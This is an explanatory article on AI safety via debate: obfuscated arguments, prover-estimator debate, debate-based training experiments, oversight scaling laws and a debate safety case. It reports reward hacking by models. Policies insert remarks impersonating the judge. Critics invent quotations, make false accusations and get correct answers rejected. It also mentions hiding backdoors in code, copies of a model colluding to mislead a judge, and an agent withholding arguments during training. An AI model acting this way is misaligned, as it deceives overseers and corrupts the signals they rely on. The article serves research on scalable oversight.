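The idea comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. They proposed training two AI agents to argue about a question or a planned action in short, alternating statements, after which a person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss. Recent experiments mostly use a lopsided version:

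1. The policy answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A critic, often the same model with different instructions, argues that the answer is wrong.
3. In some versions, the policy replies.
4. A weaker judge reads the exchange and accepts or rejects the answer.
5. If developers train on the result, the policy earns reward when the judge accepts and the critic when it rejects.

Critics and debates are used in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. The critic can defeat a wrong answer by finding one part that fails, so a policy defending that answer has to support every part. OpenAI explained when it presented debate that the two sides can narrow their dispute to a claim simple enough to judge directly, so the judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument.

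*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a change to a program that is too large for a person to review in full. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The policy traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that calls a software library. The policy cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version, so the person only has to check the version number.

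### When neither side can find the flaw

The original theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw in a bad argument. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could identify the faulty step. They call this an obfuscated argument.

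Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but the debaters can't find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, picks a number X, and splits the claim into two parts, that there are no factors below X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false but would have to factor the number to know which. If the debaters keep splitting ranges this way, they will almost always end up at a range that contains no factor, so the judge finds nothing wrong.

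In this case the honest debater could probably explain to the judge why factoring is hard and testing is easy. The physics arguments were more troublesome, because the honest ones were also long and failed if any of their many steps was wrong. Barnes and Christiano describe how to build a dishonest one. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, about ten of twenty such claims would be false, and the debater wouldn't know which.

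They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose a flaw. Suppose one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, and that error is fatal. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If at least 100 steps had to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, the same 20 checks would find an error in a fatally flawed argument about 88% of the time.

### Betting on where the flaw is

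Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *prover-estimator debate* to deal with obfuscated arguments. The critic, now called the estimator, no longer has to locate the flaw:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and bets on whether it is too high or too low.
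4. The prover breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the process repeats.
5. In the last round, a person's judgment settles the bet. In earlier rounds, the payoff depends on whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its previous ones.

Suppose a prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the estimate will be off by one point. The prover can't identify an estimate with a large error, so it gains very little from the obfuscated argument.

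The drawback is that an estimator can attack a sound argument by doubting every step a little. The protocol therefore needs *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on small changes in the probabilities. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of differing from the truth,

$$P(\text{conclusion differs from the truth}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

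An argument with a smaller $\rho$ can tolerate more error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so $\rho$ is 4. For a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, $\rho$ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to invalidate the proof.

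They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can earn a reward above a known minimum, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator, with not much more computing power, that keeps the prover's average reward low. The second result holds even when the argument is unstable, so the protocol rejects some sound arguments to keep out bad ones. Training with the protocol should also take fewer debates. With eight subclaims per round and five rounds, a critic that picked subclaims at random would need about $8^5$, or 33,000, debates to find a single flaw. With $\rho = 4$, the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows like $4^5$, or about 1,000.

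The proof rests on demanding assumptions. The honest prover has to know the answer to every subclaim it might have to defend, the person's judgment in the last round has to be right, and training has to reach an equilibrium of the game. The estimator's cost also rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round, $q$, because it contains a factor of $2^{3q}$. That is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. Even then, the guarantee is for the average over many questions, so a particular false answer can still win. (The main theorem in an early version was wrong because of how it defined stability. The revision of July 2026 corrects it.)

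In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first end-to-end test of the protocol with trained language models. They report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Debate as a training reward

Most early experiments tested debate on reading-comprehension questions, and it helped mainly when the debaters had access to the text and the judge didn't. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gain from training models to debate, also in a setting where the debaters had more information than the judge. In the same year, Kirchner and colleagues tried a related method, prover-verifier games, which trains a model to write solutions that a small verifier can check. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that this method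 rewards legible reasoning rather than true conclusions.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a critic can keep a policy from learning to fool its judge, which the work above did not establish. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an LLM judge supplies the reward. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The questions resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge.

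One model played both policy and critic, and training updated it in both roles. The judge gave eight verdicts on each answer. If six accepted the answer, the policy received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used an answer key only to measure results, except in a control run that rewarded true answers.

They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. In the terms used earlier,

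$$\text{MCC} = (T-F)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}}$$

where $T-F$ is the judge's discrimination, $a$ the policy's accuracy and $p$ the pass rate. In the run where Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts, this measure fell from 0.28 to 0.09.

Without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. Accuracy on new questions peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

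The two-point gain matters less than the fact that it lasted, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop then. The evidence for the gain is also weaker than the reported 99.9% probability of a higher peak suggests. It comes from three runs without a critic and four with one, and the probability calculation treated several answers to the same question as independent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge makes it overconfident.

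Without a critic, the policy learned to insert remarks into its answers written as if by the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of answers by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Policies trained with a critic didn't learn to insert such remarks, though they still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

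The judge's rewards carried over from training questions to new ones better than rewards based on true answers did, possibly because a trick like impersonating the judge works on any question, while mathematical skill has to fit the problem. This is also a reason to worry about a few exploitable questions in a large training set, since a policy may apply what it learns from them to other questions.

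### The critic can hack the judge too

A critic is rewarded for rejections, whether or not they are deserved. Kenton and colleagues instructed their critic to confirm correct solutions, which it did often early in training but rarely by the end. Many of its objections were genuine, such as a skipped step, but others were quibbles about whether the question meant real or complex numbers.

In early runs with no limit on length, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every question, because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of 50 to 150 words, enforced with a penalty, prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. The word limits have a drawback, because a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain.

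They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Its reliability then held up best when the policy could reply to the critic, less well with a critic alone, and worst with neither. A policy trained with the weaker judge and a chance to reply was nearly as accurate as one trained with the stronger judge and no reply. But the critic routinely invented quotations and falsely accused the policy of misreading the question, and it easily swayed the judge when the policy couldn't reply. Measuring only the policy's accuracy would have missed this.

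Some simpler remedies did worse than the judge alone. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the policy learned to exploit it faster. When the policy had to write short, numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and fell faster. In another experiment, the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved slowly, even though the same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for that directly. A critic that can tell whether a solution is right may therefore still fail to sway the judge.

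For high-stakes use, the main figure missing from this evidence is the false-accept rate, which neither MCC nor discrimination gives on its own. At peak accuracy, about a quarter of the policy's answers were still wrong.

### Why the experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an easier set of mathematics problems. The policy's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh, emphatic language, and the judge increasingly rejected those solutions.

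The difficulty of the questions probably explains part of the difference. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of its questions. If 90% of a policy's answers are right, a critic that objects only to wrong ones can win at most 10% of the time, so nearly all the extra reward it could earn would come from getting correct answers rejected. Kenton and colleagues used harder questions, on which honest criticism was rewarded more often. They also limited how much the critic could write, trained more capable models and updated all of their parameters. With so many differences, nobody can say which was decisive. Giving the critic the last word can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also had it in the main DeepMind experiment.

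Unlike a policy that hacks the judge, a critic that does so raises false rejects. These are usually the safer kind of error when accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm. But a judge that rejects whatever the critic attacks isn't checking anything, so its verdicts would be useless for deciding which answers to rely on.

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) asked whether the critic needs training. They used best-of-n selection instead, on 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They could then calculate what would happen if the policy, the critic or both chose their best option from a given number.

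On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised that score but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, rather than one at random, made almost no difference. Letting the policy reply helped with programming and puzzles but hurt performance on formal proofs, where letting the policy think for longer worked better than a debate.

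This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiments, where preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs with none. The likely reason is that training, unlike selection, can change the policy's behaviour, as when it began to impersonate the judge, and a fixed critic may not keep up. Gould and colleagues suggest that a trained critic might start to matter once the policy has learned to beat the untrained one. They also used a judge that gave its verdict without reasoning, and too few questions to detect a small benefit.

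Elasky and colleagues studied fixed models, with no training or selection, and found that a critic helped some judges and not others. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the policy argues for its answer unopposed. The judge could see the whole problem in both cases. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. They also reviewed some of the judge's correct verdicts and counted how often it had checked the answer for itself.

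| Task | Policy and critic | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

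The first gain falls to 7.3 points when the judge gets simpler instructions, and the last two are indistinguishable from zero. In the three pairings where debate helped, it cut the false-accept rate by 7 to 10 points without much change in false rejects.

In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. Because the two conditions always occurred together, five pairings can't establish whether either would be enough alone. In a June 2026 update, Elasky and colleagues add a mathematics test and describe the dividing line as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

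An auditor can test both conditions with little work before anyone builds a debate system. The critic and the judge each grade the same answers, the auditor compares both sets of grades with a hidden answer key, and someone reads a sample of the judge's explanations. The debate can be short. In the pairings where debate helped, verdicts after the critic's first statement matched those after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. That result comes from judging fixed answers, and replies may matter more in training, as they did with DeepMind's weakened judge.

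### Weak overseers and stronger opponents

All these judges were only somewhat weaker than the models they judged. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, examined how oversight changes as the difference grows. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and gave every model a chess-style Elo rating in each role. The probability that the overseer wins is

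$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_{\text{opponent}}-E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

so an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

In debate, where the overseer was the judge, more capable models were better judges but no better than weaker models at winning debates. This pattern favours the overseer, but it didn't hold on one of the four question sets, where neither judges nor debaters improved much. In the game where one model hides a backdoor in a program and another looks for it, greater ability helped the model hiding the backdoor more than the one looking for it.

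Engels and colleagues then calculated how likely oversight would be to succeed if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the best number of steps gave a 51.7% chance of success for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games. The chances were lower for stronger systems. Even the best result is far from the standards that Engels and colleagues cite for other dangerous technologies, such as fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours.

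The estimate extrapolates from lines fitted to the results of prompted models from early 2025, and it uses their Chatbot Arena scores as the measure of general ability. It also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but two copies of a capable model might instead cooperate to mislead the judge.

### What debate could justify

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what such an argument would need if it relied on debate. Its example is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. They keep training the agent through debate while it is in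 use.

The argument has four parts:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays that well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small during use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Debate would thus justify claiming a limit on how often the agent is wrong, but it wouldn't rule out any particular error, which is why the last part confines the argument to low-stakes uses. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per session and 1% are wrong, an average of ten errors. If errors were independent and sabotaging the research took 50 bad actions, the agent would almost never make enough of them in one session, but if one were enough, nearly every session would include one.

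Assuming that errors are independent is a strong assumption for a system that might be trying to cause harm. The developers would also see an average of ten errors per session if the agent made 50 in one session out of five and none in the others. Buhl and colleagues want the agent trained during the session as well as between sessions, partly to prevent this. They also propose debating each finished paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. As with a panel of judges, repetition helps less if every debate misses the same flaw.

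Much of the evidence for the four parts is missing. The developers would need to know that the agent didn't avoid some winning arguments during training to prevent them from being reinforced, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. They would also need a protocol that works despite obfuscated arguments, and human judges who don't make systematic errors on the questions that decide the debates. Buhl and colleagues state that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. The DeepMind experiment has since shown that debate training can work on mathematics, but answers to research questions are rarely as easy to check.

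In high-stakes uses, the third and fourth parts fail outright, because retraining comes too late and even a few errors are unacceptable. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating possible actions before the agent takes them, and generating many candidates so that a good one is more likely to be available. They also think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes about severe errors than about trivial ones, so the errors left after training would tend to be harmless. Ghafouri's small study of medical judges is the closest test of that idea so far, and it supports the idea only weakly.
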